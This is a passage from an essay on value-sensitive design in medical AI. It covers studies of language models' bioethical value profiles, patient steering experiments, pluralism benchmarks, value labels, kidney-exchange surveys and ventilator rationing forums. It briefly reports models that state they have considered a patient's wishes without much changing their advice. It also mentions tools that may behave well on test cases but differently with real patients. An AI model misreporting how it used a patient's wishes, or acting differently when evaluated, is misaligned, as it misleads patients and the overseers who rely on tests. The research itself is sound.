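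The result for autonomy and beneficence may also come from how the researchers wrote the cases. Patients with rare diseases often know more about their condition than their doctors do, and the study's definition of autonomy includes understanding the facts and being able to reason about them. The woman who wants gene therapy has had thorough counselling and is "fully capable of comprehending the complex uncertainties". A patient like her is easier to side with than someone in a psychiatric emergency.

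The two studies also used different prompts. VALUEPRISM told the models to act as physicians advising their own patients and let them write freely, while Zhao and colleagues gave them no role and accepted only the letter A or B. A physician's role may encourage a model to put the patient's health first. Nobody has yet tested the same models on both sets of cases with both kinds of prompt, which would show how much each difference matters.

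Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the models give more weight to equal shares than to need, which seems premature. Options based on equality made up the largest part of the justice choices, but this may be only because more cases offered them, and the published head-to-head comparisons are between the four principles, not between equality and need. Their equality category is also close to cost control, since it concerns whether an expensive therapy takes too much of a limited budget. Without physicians' answers to the same cases, we cannot tell whether doctors would have chosen differently.

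### How far to trust the profiles

The forced choice between two options is the most obvious weakness of both studies. In one VALUEPRISM case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. Her parents want every treatment to continue, but some of the staff think this is doing her more harm than good. Many doctors would propose continuing for a few days and then deciding again, but the case is written so that this is not feasible. Good doctors often resolve a conflict by finding a third option or by talking to the family until they agree, and neither study can measure how well a chatbot does this. Watching and waiting was one of the answers the models gave for the woman with anorexia.

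In the baby's case, respect for autonomy could only mean deferring to her parents, because she has no wishes about her treatment. A model that gives parents less authority than doctors give them might still defer to a competent adult, but a single share for autonomy can't show the difference.

The physicians were unpaid volunteers who each gave about an hour, and most came from academic medical centres in the United States. Doctors in small American practices may have different priorities, and doctors in countries where families play a larger part in medical decisions very probably do.

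The tags are a more serious problem, because the calculation depends on them. Eight physicians tagged all the cases again without seeing the original tags, and any two of them agreed only 59% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all, and seldom about whether it promoted or violated that principle. In the psychiatric case, for example, an involuntary hold clearly violates autonomy, but a reasonable person could say that it has nothing to do with justice. These eight physicians had also helped to build or approve the cases, so outsiders might agree even less.

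When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the profiles with the new tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order for all four values. The findings that GPT-5.2 puts beneficence first and Claude Opus 4.5 puts nonmaleficence first are therefore not settled. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the farthest. OpenAI helped to pay for the study, but the poor result for its own model is not a sign of favouritism.

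The number of outliers is also uncertain. A different statistical method raised the physicians' share for autonomy from 43.7% to 55.8% and flagged the same four models, plus four more as likely outliers. Because each physician gave only one answer per case, that method pulls the physicians' profiles closer together, which makes it easier for a model to look unusual. It still seems fairly safe to say that some models give patients' wishes less weight than doctors do.

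Even a perfect set of tags would leave some doubt about what the weights represent, because advisers can reach the same recommendation for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the explanations in seven cases where all five models had answered no, and found that the main reasons differed materially in two. A profile inferred from choices describes a pattern in the recommendations. This is enough to warn a patient about the advice she is likely to get, but it may not explain the pattern. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MedConstBench* that the pattern can also change with the instructions a hospital gives the model (the next section discusses steering).

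### A newer model, and six different answers

Newer models have since replaced the ones that both studies tested. Chandak and colleagues ran one of the newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, through the same 50 cases in July 2026. Its share for autonomy was 12.0%, about twice that of GPT-5.2, while its share for justice fell from 14.2% to 5.9%. Beneficence still had the largest share, at 68.7%. The model's distance from the physicians was 0.141, just inside the limit of 0.147, so it is no longer an outlier by the study's own test. But its share for autonomy is still lower than that of any physician on the panel.

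There do not seem to be any VALUEPRISM results for models released after that. One repeat can't show whether newer models in general give more weight to patients' wishes. A rise from 6% to 12% may not mean much, because the shares depend so much on the tags.

The newer model was also more consistent: at least nine of its ten answers matched in 46 of the 50 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. The two models' usual recommendations differed in six cases. Doctors also change their minds, but they do so individually and can tell their patients why. When a company replaces a model, the advice in cases like these changes for everyone who asks, and a patient who consulted the old version has no way of knowing that the new one would have advised her differently.

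## Designs for individual care: showing a tool's values and letting patients change them

A patient who knew which values shape a chatbot's advice could take them into account when reading it. If she could change those values, the advice might suit her from the start. Researchers have proposed designs for showing patients a tool's values and for letting patients change them, and have begun to test some of these designs, mostly on language models.

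### One question, three kinds of answer

Tom is 66 and has a slow-growing prostate cancer. He asks a chatbot whether to have surgery or let his doctors monitor it. Surgery may get rid of the cancer but can leave him impotent or incontinent. Monitoring puts off those harms, perhaps for good, but he has to live with a cancer that might spread.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could respect disagreement about such a question. An Overton-pluralist model gives all the reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable.) An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Tom would read the case for surgery, radiation and monitoring, ideally with the priorities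 that would lead a man to choose each.

A steerable model adopts the viewpoint someone gives it. If Tom says he couldn't bear to leave a cancer untreated, the model recommends surgery. If he says his sex life matters more to him than a small reduction in risk, it recommends monitoring.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is useful for predicting survey results, but Tom would get advice picked at random, as with the weighted coin described earlier.

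Steering suits Tom's decision best because he will live with the result, but he should see the range of answers first. If he begins by saying that he wants the cancer out, a steerable model may recommend surgery before he has learned that many men safely wait. The distribution can also help him, since hearing that, say, 60 in 100 men like him chose monitoring would show him that it isn't an unusual choice. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each answer has, so that a fringe view doesn't get the same standing as a well-supported one. For a medical question, the strength of the evidence seems a better guide than popularity.

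Someone also has to decide which viewpoints a model's advice may be based on. For example, a patient might refuse chemotherapy and ask for advice that assumes it is a poison with no benefits. The model can give advice that respects her decision without repeating the false claim that chemotherapy has no benefits.

Steering a model by a patient's group is riskier than steering it by what the patient says, because broad labels invite stereotypes, as Sorensen and colleagues warn. Isaac Kohane's Human Values Project (described in Harvard Magazine) compares models' decisions with those of communities in places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities, and examines whether developers can adjust models to local clinical values. A local default may well be better than an American one used everywhere, but Tom could still disagree with most of his neighbours. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in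 *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a system matching a population's views may still give an individual user an unsuitable answer. They add that predicting one user's preferences doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements within a population.

### A label for a tool's values

Goldberg and colleagues, whose paper in NEJM AI described the young woman with anorexia, also imagine a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A tool shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes. A tool tuned by an insurer recommends watchful waiting and suggests that physical therapy could speed his recovery. Doctors could defend either recommendation, but the man sees only the medical reason for it, not that a scan would earn the hospital money or that waiting would save the insurer money.

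One proposed remedy is a "Values In the Model" (VIM) label for AI tools. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would help build a large library of short cases in which values conflict, recording how each group resolves them. Testers would then run an AI tool through the same cases. The label might show that the tool usually sides with most insurers and against most patients, or that it leans towards intervention. Developers would also list on the label anything they had deliberately built in, such as an instruction to take the viewpoint of a provider that wants to maximise its fees.

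The label would separate decisions about business and shared resources from decisions made on behalf of one patient. This distinction is sensible, but the same recommendation can fall into either category. The insurer's tool may advise against a scan because it probably wouldn't help the man or because it would cost the insurer money. One way to find out which reason applies would be to run the same case twice and change only who pays.

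Comparing a tool with each group's majority could also mislead. If ten cases each split clinicians 47% to 53%, as the anorexia case did, a tool that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% and one that always gave the minority's answer would score 0%, even though 47% of clinicians would agree with the second tool in every case. Reporting the average share of each group that agrees with the tool would be better.

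Goldberg and colleagues also want hospitals to log what AI tools do, with the full clinical context, through a proposed system called MEDLOG. The logs could reveal when a tool behaves well on test cases but differently with patients. The library would need regular renewal, because developers are likely to train new models on any widely used test.

It is unclear who would issue the labels. Basu notes that the project behind the proposal concluded that no existing organisation combines the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. Harvard Medical School, the hospital system MaineHealth, Northeastern University's Roux Institute and NEJM AI hosted the project's 2025 conference, according to the HMS Center for Bioethics (2025). A group like that could build the library, but to grade the results it would need some independence from hospital systems, because they also buy and configure these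 tools. Developers know their products best but have the most to gain from a flattering label. A label on the underlying model would not reflect any instructions that an insurer adds later, so testers should examine the tool as installed.

A label is more likely to change a doctor's decisions if it shows how strongly a tool favours intervention. Suppose that 2 of every 100 men with this sort of back pain have a serious cause, and that both tools recommend a scan for those two. The hospital's tool recommends scans for 80 of the 100 men and the insurer's for 10. A man has a 2.5% chance of a serious cause if the hospital's tool recommends a scan, and a 20% chance if the insurer's does. A doctor who knew this would have a good reason to treat the same advice differently. The label "leans towards intervention" is much less useful because it doesn't show by how much, and a patient in pain may not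 read it at all.

The label would probably matter more to whoever chooses the tool. A hospital's ethics committee could use it to reject a product that overrides patients' wishes too readily, but an insurer could use it to find the product that refuses the most scans.

### When a model is told what the patient wants

A label would matter less if a model reliably adapted to each patient. In March 2026, Basu published one of the first direct tests of this. He took two cases from the notes of American care workers: a patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care doctor, and a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. To each case he added either one of twelve statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or a note that the patient had stated no preference. Four models each answered all 26 versions, for a total of 104 trials.

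Each model recommended a treatment and rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu measured how far the rating moved from the version with no stated preference, as a share of the scale's four-point range. For eight statements, he had also predicted which way the rating would move; for example, someone who wants the safest option should get less aggressive advice.

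| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift, as a share of the range | Shifts in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

Whenever a patient had stated a preference, the models' output included a statement that it had been acknowledged. Yet the models' ratings changed by only about half a point to one point on average, and sometimes not in the predicted direction. A chatbot's statement that it has considered a patient's wishes is therefore not good evidence that they changed its advice.

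It is harder to conclude that the shifts were too small. A model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point, or 0.25 of the range, however strongly a patient wants gentler care. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 3 to 1, the lowest score, for patients who put quality of life first, wanted the safest option or preferred natural approaches. The averages also include four statements that Basu didn't expect to affect aggressiveness, such as a wish to hear all the options. Some advice shouldn't change much with a patient's values. A person with chest discomfort may need the same first tests whether she cares more about the length or the quality of her life.

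The experiment was very small, with two cases and one run of each version. No clinician checked the ratings, so a model could have changed its rating while recommending the same treatment, or the reverse. The results are too limited to rank the four models.

Basu then tried six changes to the prompt, using only GPT-5.2 and the patient with chest discomfort. The two best each raised the number of shifts in the predicted direction from four of eight to five. One had the model score each treatment against the patient's values, and the other had it first state its own default leanings, much like a VIM label written by the model itself. Chance could easily explain either improvement. Having the model list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. Adding a second round in which the model audited its advice for ethics had no effect because the audit was never fed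 back into the recommendation, so that idea still needs a proper test.

GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case, while Claude's rating was 2 for both. Basu concludes that labels need separate entries for different fields of medicine. That is plausible, but each field had only one case, so the difference could come from the particular patients.

Chandak and colleagues found models that discussed both sides of a dilemma and then kept making the same choice. They regard it as an open question whether anyone can steer a model to different priorities.

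### Measuring how many views an answer includes

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure all three kinds of pluralism on health questions in *VITAL*, using 13,601 short situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions from existing surveys, polls and sets of moral dilemmas. For the Overton test, each situation has a list of relevant values. The list for "Abstain from vaccination", for instance, is health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. A second model checks which of these the answer expresses, so an answer that covers two of the three scores 67%. The steering test checks whether the model's answer fits a value or group that the researchers specify. The distributional test compares the model's spread of answers with that of real respondents.

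Shetty and colleagues used the benchmark to test Modular Pluralism, a method in which a main model draws on several smaller ones trained on the views of different communities. On the Overton test, asking the model to include diverse views worked better than Modular Pluralism for all eight models in their usual, aligned versions. ChatGPT covered 32% of the listed values with such a prompt, 27% with no special instruction and 18% with Modular Pluralism. Length explains part of the gap, because longer answers tend to score higher and ChatGPT's answers averaged about twelve sentences with the prompt and five with Modular Pluralism.

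In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) replaced the community models with invented characters. In their method, EthosAgents, one model writes six characters for each situation, each with a core value, an ethical theory, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One character, a "Public Health Steward", cares about collective wellbeing and reasons as a utilitarian. Another model writes a comment from each character's viewpoint. The main model then summarises the comments, picks the one that best fits a requested value, or combines them into a distribution.

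EthosAgents covered more values than the same model with no special instruction for five of the seven models tested. The best result was 44%, up from 32%, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, but ChatGPT fell from 27% to 21%. Zhong and colleagues left out the simple prompt that had done so well in the earlier study. Compared with those earlier results, EthosAgents scored higher with only three of the seven models, and one of those three results depends on a score of 43% for a model that another table in the paper puts at 25.5%. Two of the co-authors did the human ratings.

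EthosAgents reached about 58% to 67% accuracy on steering with most models. The questions had 2.3 options on average, so guessing would score at least about 44%. Even the best of these systems failed to reflect the requested value about a third of the time, which would be a poor record for a tool meant to follow a patient's wishes. These models are now old and mostly small, and current ones may do much better.

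*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. The system picks the six most relevant values from a pool of 31, pushes the model towards each in turn and combines the results. It covered more values than EthosAgents in five of seven cases and more than the simple prompt in all seven, though usually by only two or three points. Its coverage still ranged from 31% to 44%.

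These scores are weak evidence of whether a patient like Tom would get good advice. Many VITAL items concern public morality more than clinical care, and human reviewers judged only 80% of a sample to be about health. An answer can also get credit for a value by mentioning it in half a sentence. The characters in EthosAgents are even further removed from real patients, because a model made them up. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating an invented perspective as if it were data about a real population. Reading the views of six imaginary characters might remind Tom of a consideration he had missed, but he couldn't learn from them what men with prostate cancer think.

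### Designs that avoid the conflict

A designer can sometimes avoid ranking two conflicting values by choosing a design that serves both. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon describe two such "conflict bypasses" in *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses* (2024), which reviews 115 papers on values in medical AI.

The first approach is to ask what purpose a value serves. Hospitals often have to choose between a more accurate algorithm and one that doctors can understand. If they want doctors to understand it mainly so that somebody is accountable for mistakes, they could use the more accurate algorithm and secure accountability through audits and clearly assigned responsibility. This approach fails when people care about a value for its own sake. A patient may feel she is owed an explanation, and an audit wouldn't satisfy her.

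The second bypass is value flexibility, McDougall's proposal for Watson for Oncology. It works well when different people want different things. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon add that it can help when people mean different things by the same word. For one user of a home-care robot, privacy may mean keeping the robot out of her bedroom, while for another it means only that the robot doesn't store recordings, and the robot can have a setting for each. Flexibility doesn't help one person who wants two things that the technology can't provide together.

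For treatment ranking, a flexible tool should also show how close the decision is. In the earlier example, treatments A and B tie if a month of feeling ill is worth half a good month. A patient who answers 0.55 gets scores of 8.4 and 8.1, and a list that just puts A first would hide that a slightly lower answer could reverse the order. The tool could instead show her that the two are nearly equal given her priorities, and let her try other answers.

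In breast screening, the first bypass may satisfy women who object to AI because they want a person to answer for the result, provided a named radiologist takes responsibility for it. Women who don't want AI used in their screening at all need the right to refuse it.

Near the end of life, a patient's own values often conflict. She may want to live as long as possible and also to spend that time at home, so asking her to move a slider between the two would be unhelpful. A doctor might find a treatment she can have at home, which is one reason to use the software only to prompt a conversation. Tools that predict a patient's preferences are a last resort for patients who can no longer have that conversation.

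For suicide alerts, a better version of OpenAI's Trusted Contact might let people choose, while well, to delay any later removal of the contact by a day or two. This would briefly limit their freedom, but only in a way they had agreed to.

Few teams seem to be building medical AI around patients' values in this way. *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, a narrative review, found only a few applied studies, almost all from the United States and Western Europe. Most of the values they examined concerned professional or individual practice. The review concluded that the evidence was too limited to recommend the approach widely.

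### When adjusting to the patient goes wrong

Letting patients adjust a tool presupposes that they are able to decide. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon discuss a device that guides people with dementia through a city, with settings that favour either freedom or safety. A man who chooses freedom may end up in the middle of a four-lane road. If he understood the danger when he chose that setting, his choice deserves some weight, but someone should check from time to time whether he still understands it. Steering a model can also hide the question of capacity. For the woman with anorexia, a model's answer may support respecting her refusal if the prompt includes that she values control over her body, and support the feeding tube if it includes that she wants to live. Neither answer helps her doctors judge whether the illness has taken away her ability to decide.

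Patients' wishes also change, so a tool shouldn't keep using an old answer. How often it should ask again depends on what the patient could lose. Tom can start with monitoring and have surgery next year, but he can't undo an operation. If he chooses surgery, the tool should ask him to confirm shortly before the operation, especially if he decided in the week of his diagnosis. If he chooses monitoring, it should ask again whenever a test suggests that the cancer is growing, since he could lose the chance of a cure by waiting too long.

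A model that adapts to its user may also skew its forecasts toward what the user wants to hear. If Tom says he hopes to avoid surgery, the model should give more weight to the side effects, but it shouldn't lower its estimate of the chance that his cancer will spread. His wishes can change how good or bad an outcome is for him without changing its probability. Developers could test for this by asking for the same forecast before and after a patient states a preference. Any difference would be a fault, unless the statement also contained medical information.

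Finally, some choices harm other people. VITAL's vaccination example includes a duty to protect others, and a patient who steers a chatbot towards autonomy might never hear about it. She may still be entitled to refuse the vaccine, but the chatbot should tell her, whatever her settings, that refusing could put a neighbour with a weak immune system at risk. Her settings should be limited in the same way when she wants more of something scarce. If a chatbot helps all its users argue for the earliest appointment, they can't all get it, and patients who don't use the chatbot would wait longer.

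## Designs for shared resources: how a public can choose one rule

Tom would rather live with a slow-growing cancer than risk incontinence, while another patient would rather take that risk. A steerable model could suit them both, but it can't suit two people who need the same liver. If a ranking gives the liver to George, Leila has to keep waiting, even if she thinks the ranking is wrong. The designs below are meant to choose a rule in a way that people like her could accept as fair.

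### Agreeing on how to decide

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin thought that people would find it easier to agree on a fair process than on principles of fair allocation, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains. Their framework, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out in a study of a Ugandan hospital:

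- **Relevance:** decisions must rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
- **Publicity:** everyone can find out what the decisions are and the reasons for them.
- **Appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can revise it in response.
- **Enforcement:** a regulator, or the institution itself, makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

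Several national and regional health bodies have adopted the framework since the late 1990s, according to *The ethical canary*, which also describes the main criticisms. One is that the relevance test is too vague. "George will die sooner" and "Leila has more years ahead of her" are both relevant reasons, so the test doesn't choose between them. Critics also object that the framework disregards some kinds of reason, such as those based on faith, which matter to many of the people who must obey the rule. And people can disagree about procedures as well as principles, for example about who should hear an appeal.

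These criticisms show that a fair process can't replace an argument about the rule itself. But the process can still exclude a lot, including secret formulas and refusals that nobody can challenge.

The conditions are harder to meet in a crisis. *SARS and hospital priority setting* examined a Toronto hospital during the 2003 SARS epidemic. The hospital regularly published its decisions by email and online, and its chief executive answered challenges directly. But patients and families could not find out the reasons for many decisions, including the policy on visitors. The study recommended a formal appeals process.

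### Asking the public how to break a tie

Some people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to give one but isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. Suppose Vera has blood type A and her husband has type B, while Hugo and Walter each have type B and a sister with type A. Vera can swap with Hugo or Walter, but not both. Two patients get a kidney either way, so an algorithm that maximises the number of transplants scores both swaps equally, and details of the software determine which man misses out.

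Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested a way for the public to break such ties. They first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The researchers kept three: age (80 mentions in favour, 10 against), health-related behaviour (53 in favour, 5 against) and general health (44 in favour, 9 against). Age came first, but the researchers had given it as an example.

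They then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 people looked at all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get the one available kidney.

The researchers turned the choices into weights using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient a score. If two patients have scores *p* and *q*, the model predicts that people will choose the first with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*).

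| Imaginary patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, drank rarely, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, drank rarely, skin cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70, drank rarely, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, skin cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, drank rarely, skin cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
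| 70, drank heavily, skin cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The first patient's score is about four times the second's, so the model predicts that 81% (1/1.236) of people would choose the first. This doesn't mean people consider the first patient's life four times as valuable.

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number, so it never gives up a transplant to help a favoured patient. The survey had not covered whether one favoured patient should outweigh two others, so Freedman and colleagues thought it would be wrong to use the scores to decide that.

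They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The algorithm matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. Without them, all eight kinds of patient had about the same chance of a match, but with them the highest-scoring kind got a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all of the change affected pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. An elderly heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type would lose very little, while one with type O could lose a good chance of a kidney, although nobody in the survey had asked for a penalty that depends on blood type.

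When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results hardly changed. The results therefore depend heavily on the order and little on the exact weights, and a narrow majority can determine the order. If 51% of people prefer one kind of patient to another, the preferred kind wins every tie.

A lottery with odds of 51 to 49 would reflect the survey better. When there is only one kidney, one of the two patients has to go without it anyway, so deciding by chance seems less unfair here than it did for medical advice. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), accounts better for the disagreement by using a statistical model that economists developed to study car buyers with different tastes.

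### What a quick survey misses

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants may not represent the public, and nobody told them the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. A comparison between people aged 30 and 70 is also little help in choosing between a patient of 45 and one of 60. The survey described an ordinary waiting list, but patients in an exchange bring a donor with them, and some people may think this changes what those patients are owed.

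The first survey also can't show that people reject an attribute they didn't mention. Nine people wanted the policy to consider criminal records and four did not, so this attribute failed only because few people thought of it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that 30 people might have said yes if asked directly. They left race out of the profiles because most people found it unacceptable, but acknowledge that subtler bias could remain.

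They also point out that people's moral judgments can be inconsistent over time as well as differ from one person to another. Later work, such as *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), examines the stability of these judgments. Participants in the kidney survey typically made all 28 choices in about seven minutes without discussing them with anyone, and they might have changed some of their choices if they had.

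### Rationing ventilators in Maryland

Between 2012 and 2014, researchers in Maryland held 15 half-day forums at which 324 people discussed who should get a ventilator in a severe flu pandemic (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018, *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters*). Members of the public and professionals in health or disaster response attended separate forums, so that the professionals' expertise would not sway the others. Participants read background material, discussed six principles in small groups with a trained facilitator, and questioned experts, who were told to stick to facts. Participants then said how often each principle should guide decisions.

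| Give priority to | Often or always | Never or rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Those most likely to survive the current illness | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Those likely to live longest after recovery | 56.3% | 16.4% |
| Those with particular value to others in a pandemic | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| Those who have lived through fewer stages of life | 29.5% | 28.4% |
| Those who came first | 21.1% | 47.8% |
| The winners of a lottery | 4.2% | 81.8% |

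Most forum participants wanted survival to count for a lot, but not to be the only consideration, and hardly anyone wanted a lottery. They were evenly split on favouring people who have lived through fewer stages of life. Those who supported "value to others" disagreed about what it meant. Some meant usefulness during the pandemic and others meant skills for rebuilding society afterwards, a difference that a short survey would have missed.

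The hardest question was whether doctors should ever take a ventilator from a patient who needs it to survive and give it to someone else. On this question, 122 people changed their minds, about half of those who answered it both before and after the discussion. By the end, 63% said yes, 22% said no and 15% were unsure.

These answers can conflict. Few participants wanted to treat people in order of arrival, but that is roughly what happens once every ventilator is in use if doctors may never move one to another patient. Biddison and colleagues use this point to argue for having some way to reallocate ventilators. Their argument seems right, although someone could consistently accept treatment in order of arrival, even while thinking it a bad system, so that no patient who still needs a ventilator loses it.

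The participants' views also differed by race. After adjustment for age, sex and location, African American participants had about a third of the odds of white participants of wanting to give frequent priority to those likely to live longest. If 60% of white participants wanted this, for example, about 34% of African American participants would. African American participants were more likely to favour first come, first served. The reasons can't be determined from the forums, but some members of the public worried that rationing would repeat existing inequalities, such as those between insured and uninsured people.

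The state framework that followed the forums, *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (2017), left out the principle of value to others, even though nearly half of the participants wanted it to count often or always. There are good reasons to be wary of this principle, since it could easily reward status. But when a framework departs from what the public said, its writers should explain why, or people may reasonably doubt that the forums mattered.

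### From "likely to survive" to a score

The participants had chosen principles, but a doctor with two patients and one ventilator also needs a way to estimate who is more likely to live. Like many American plans, Maryland's used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse function, for a total of 0 to 24. In Maryland's plan, patients with fewer than 9 points had the highest priority and those with 15 or more had the lowest.

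*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) checked the score against records of 111,885 intensive care stays. In Maryland's top group, 4.6% of Black patients died in hospital, compared with 5.7% of white patients, so the score had made Black patients look sicker than they were. Part of the problem seems to be creatinine, the same blood measurement that caused the dispute over the kidney equation. In *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, a study of COVID-19 patients, Black patients had higher scores than white patients but not a significantly higher death rate.

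Miller and colleagues calculate that raising the cut-offs by two points for Black patients would equalise the odds of death among the Black and white patients who qualify. In a severe shortage, Maryland's system would then give top priority to 1,086 more of the Black patients' stays, more than half of the 2,074 it would otherwise exclude.

That figure is less certain than it looks, because the patients it would add have scores of 9 or 10, and among patients with 9 to 11 points, 26.2% of Black patients died, compared with 23.8% of white patients. This gap could be due to chance and might change after adjusting for differences between hospitals. But the lower death rate in the top group may come mostly from Black patients with very low scores, who would get a ventilator anyway. To set a fair cut-off, a state needs to compare patients close to it, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they looked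 for equally sick patients at the margin.

*SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* found that age alone predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients better than the SOFA score did. Many guidelines treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that survival was unlikely, but only a third of the COVID-19 patients with such scores died.

A state could predict survival more accurately by using age, but it would then favour younger people, and the Maryland participants disagreed about whether that was acceptable. Some might accept age as evidence of who will survive and still reject the idea that the young deserve more. Others might object to any use of age that puts older people at a disadvantage, whatever the reason for it. The forums did not settle this because participants discussed principles rather than the score that would apply them.

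### Turning the principles into numbers

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) tried to turn the principles of Beauchamp and Childress into a program. Their prototype, METHAD, advises on whether to go ahead with a treatment when the ethics are disputed. The user enters 20 facts, such as how much longer the patient might live, whether the patient can make decisions, and how well any written instructions fit the situation.

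The program is a small network in which some points stand for facts and others for principles. Each point multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and passes that value on. This repeats until the values settle. The final answer runs from 0, strongly against treatment, to 1, strongly in favour. To find the weights, the researchers started with random guesses and repeatedly combined and altered the best ones. They judged the guesses on 69 cases, mostly from textbooks, by comparing the program's answers with the textbooks' answers. Where there was no textbook answer, they used their own ethics team's view of what an ethics committee would probably decide.

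METHAD agreed with these answers in 92% of the cases used to train it and in 75% of cases it had not seen. It did particularly poorly when competent patients refused a very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses refusing blood, and its support for treating them was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. When a program adds up weighted considerations, a large enough benefit can outweigh a refusal, whereas most ethicists think a competent refusal should be final. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding more training cases in which autonomy determines the answer. A rule blocking any treatment that a competent adult refuses would be safer, because no combination of benefits could override it.

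METHAD leaves out justice. Meier and colleagues explain that countries and philosophers disagree so much about fair shares that including it would have meant building in political assumptions. This was a sensible decision for a prototype, but it means that METHAD can't be used to decide who should get the last ventilator. Meier and colleagues nonetheless suggest that such programs could one day help in emergencies that require more moral decisions than people can make, though patients often compete for beds in those emergencies.

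Chandak and colleagues discuss panels of several language models as a way to expose doctors to different priorities, but say that nobody knows whether combining the models would give better or more pluralist advice. A panel would still depend on someone's judgment about which models to include, how many to use and whether their votes count equally. Running several models also costs more and takes longer.

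A panel's advice depends on which models are in it. In their study, the four models whose value profiles differed most from the physicians' all gave autonomy much less weight than the physicians did. A panel of those four would probably advise against patients' wishes more often than the physicians would, and a majority vote could make that advice look more neutral than it is. A panel seems more useful if it shows a committee where the models disagree and why, and leaves the decision to people who can be held accountable for it.

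### Who votes, and in what order

Human panels have the same problem. In Maryland, participants also said which principle should come first. Among the public, 35% chose survival of the current illness and 29% chose length of life after recovery. Among professionals, 23% chose survival of the current illness and 55% chose length of life. Length of life led overall, by 38% to 31%, because professionals made up about a third of respondents. If the group had been closer to the general population, survival of the current illness would probably have led. In the example of the single intensive care bed, that change would move the bed from Ben to Carla.

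Professionals know more about who will survive, but this doesn't give them special authority to decide whether a long life should count for more than a short one. It seems better for them to supply the facts and for a randomly chosen group of citizens to decide how much each principle matters. Patients should also have a large role because they know what waiting is like, though a panel made up only of current patients might neglect people who will need the same care later. The Maryland researchers could not afford random selection, and a forum that takes half a day will always exclude some people who can't spare the time.

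Even with the right members, a vote may not produce a clear answer. Yu and colleagues note that voting procedures have inherent limits as a way to find a group's preferences. The best-known limit, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, can appear with only three voters. Suppose a committee has to choose a rule for allocating donor livers.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
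|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Need | Benefit | Utility |
| Bruno | Benefit | Utility | Need |
| Chloe | Utility | Need | Benefit |

All three rankings are reasonable. Amira wants to rescue the dying and ranks benefit second because it takes need into account. Bruno wants each liver to add as much life as possible. Chloe wants livers to go to people who will do well, but she distrusts benefit because it depends on two uncertain predictions, so she ranks need second.

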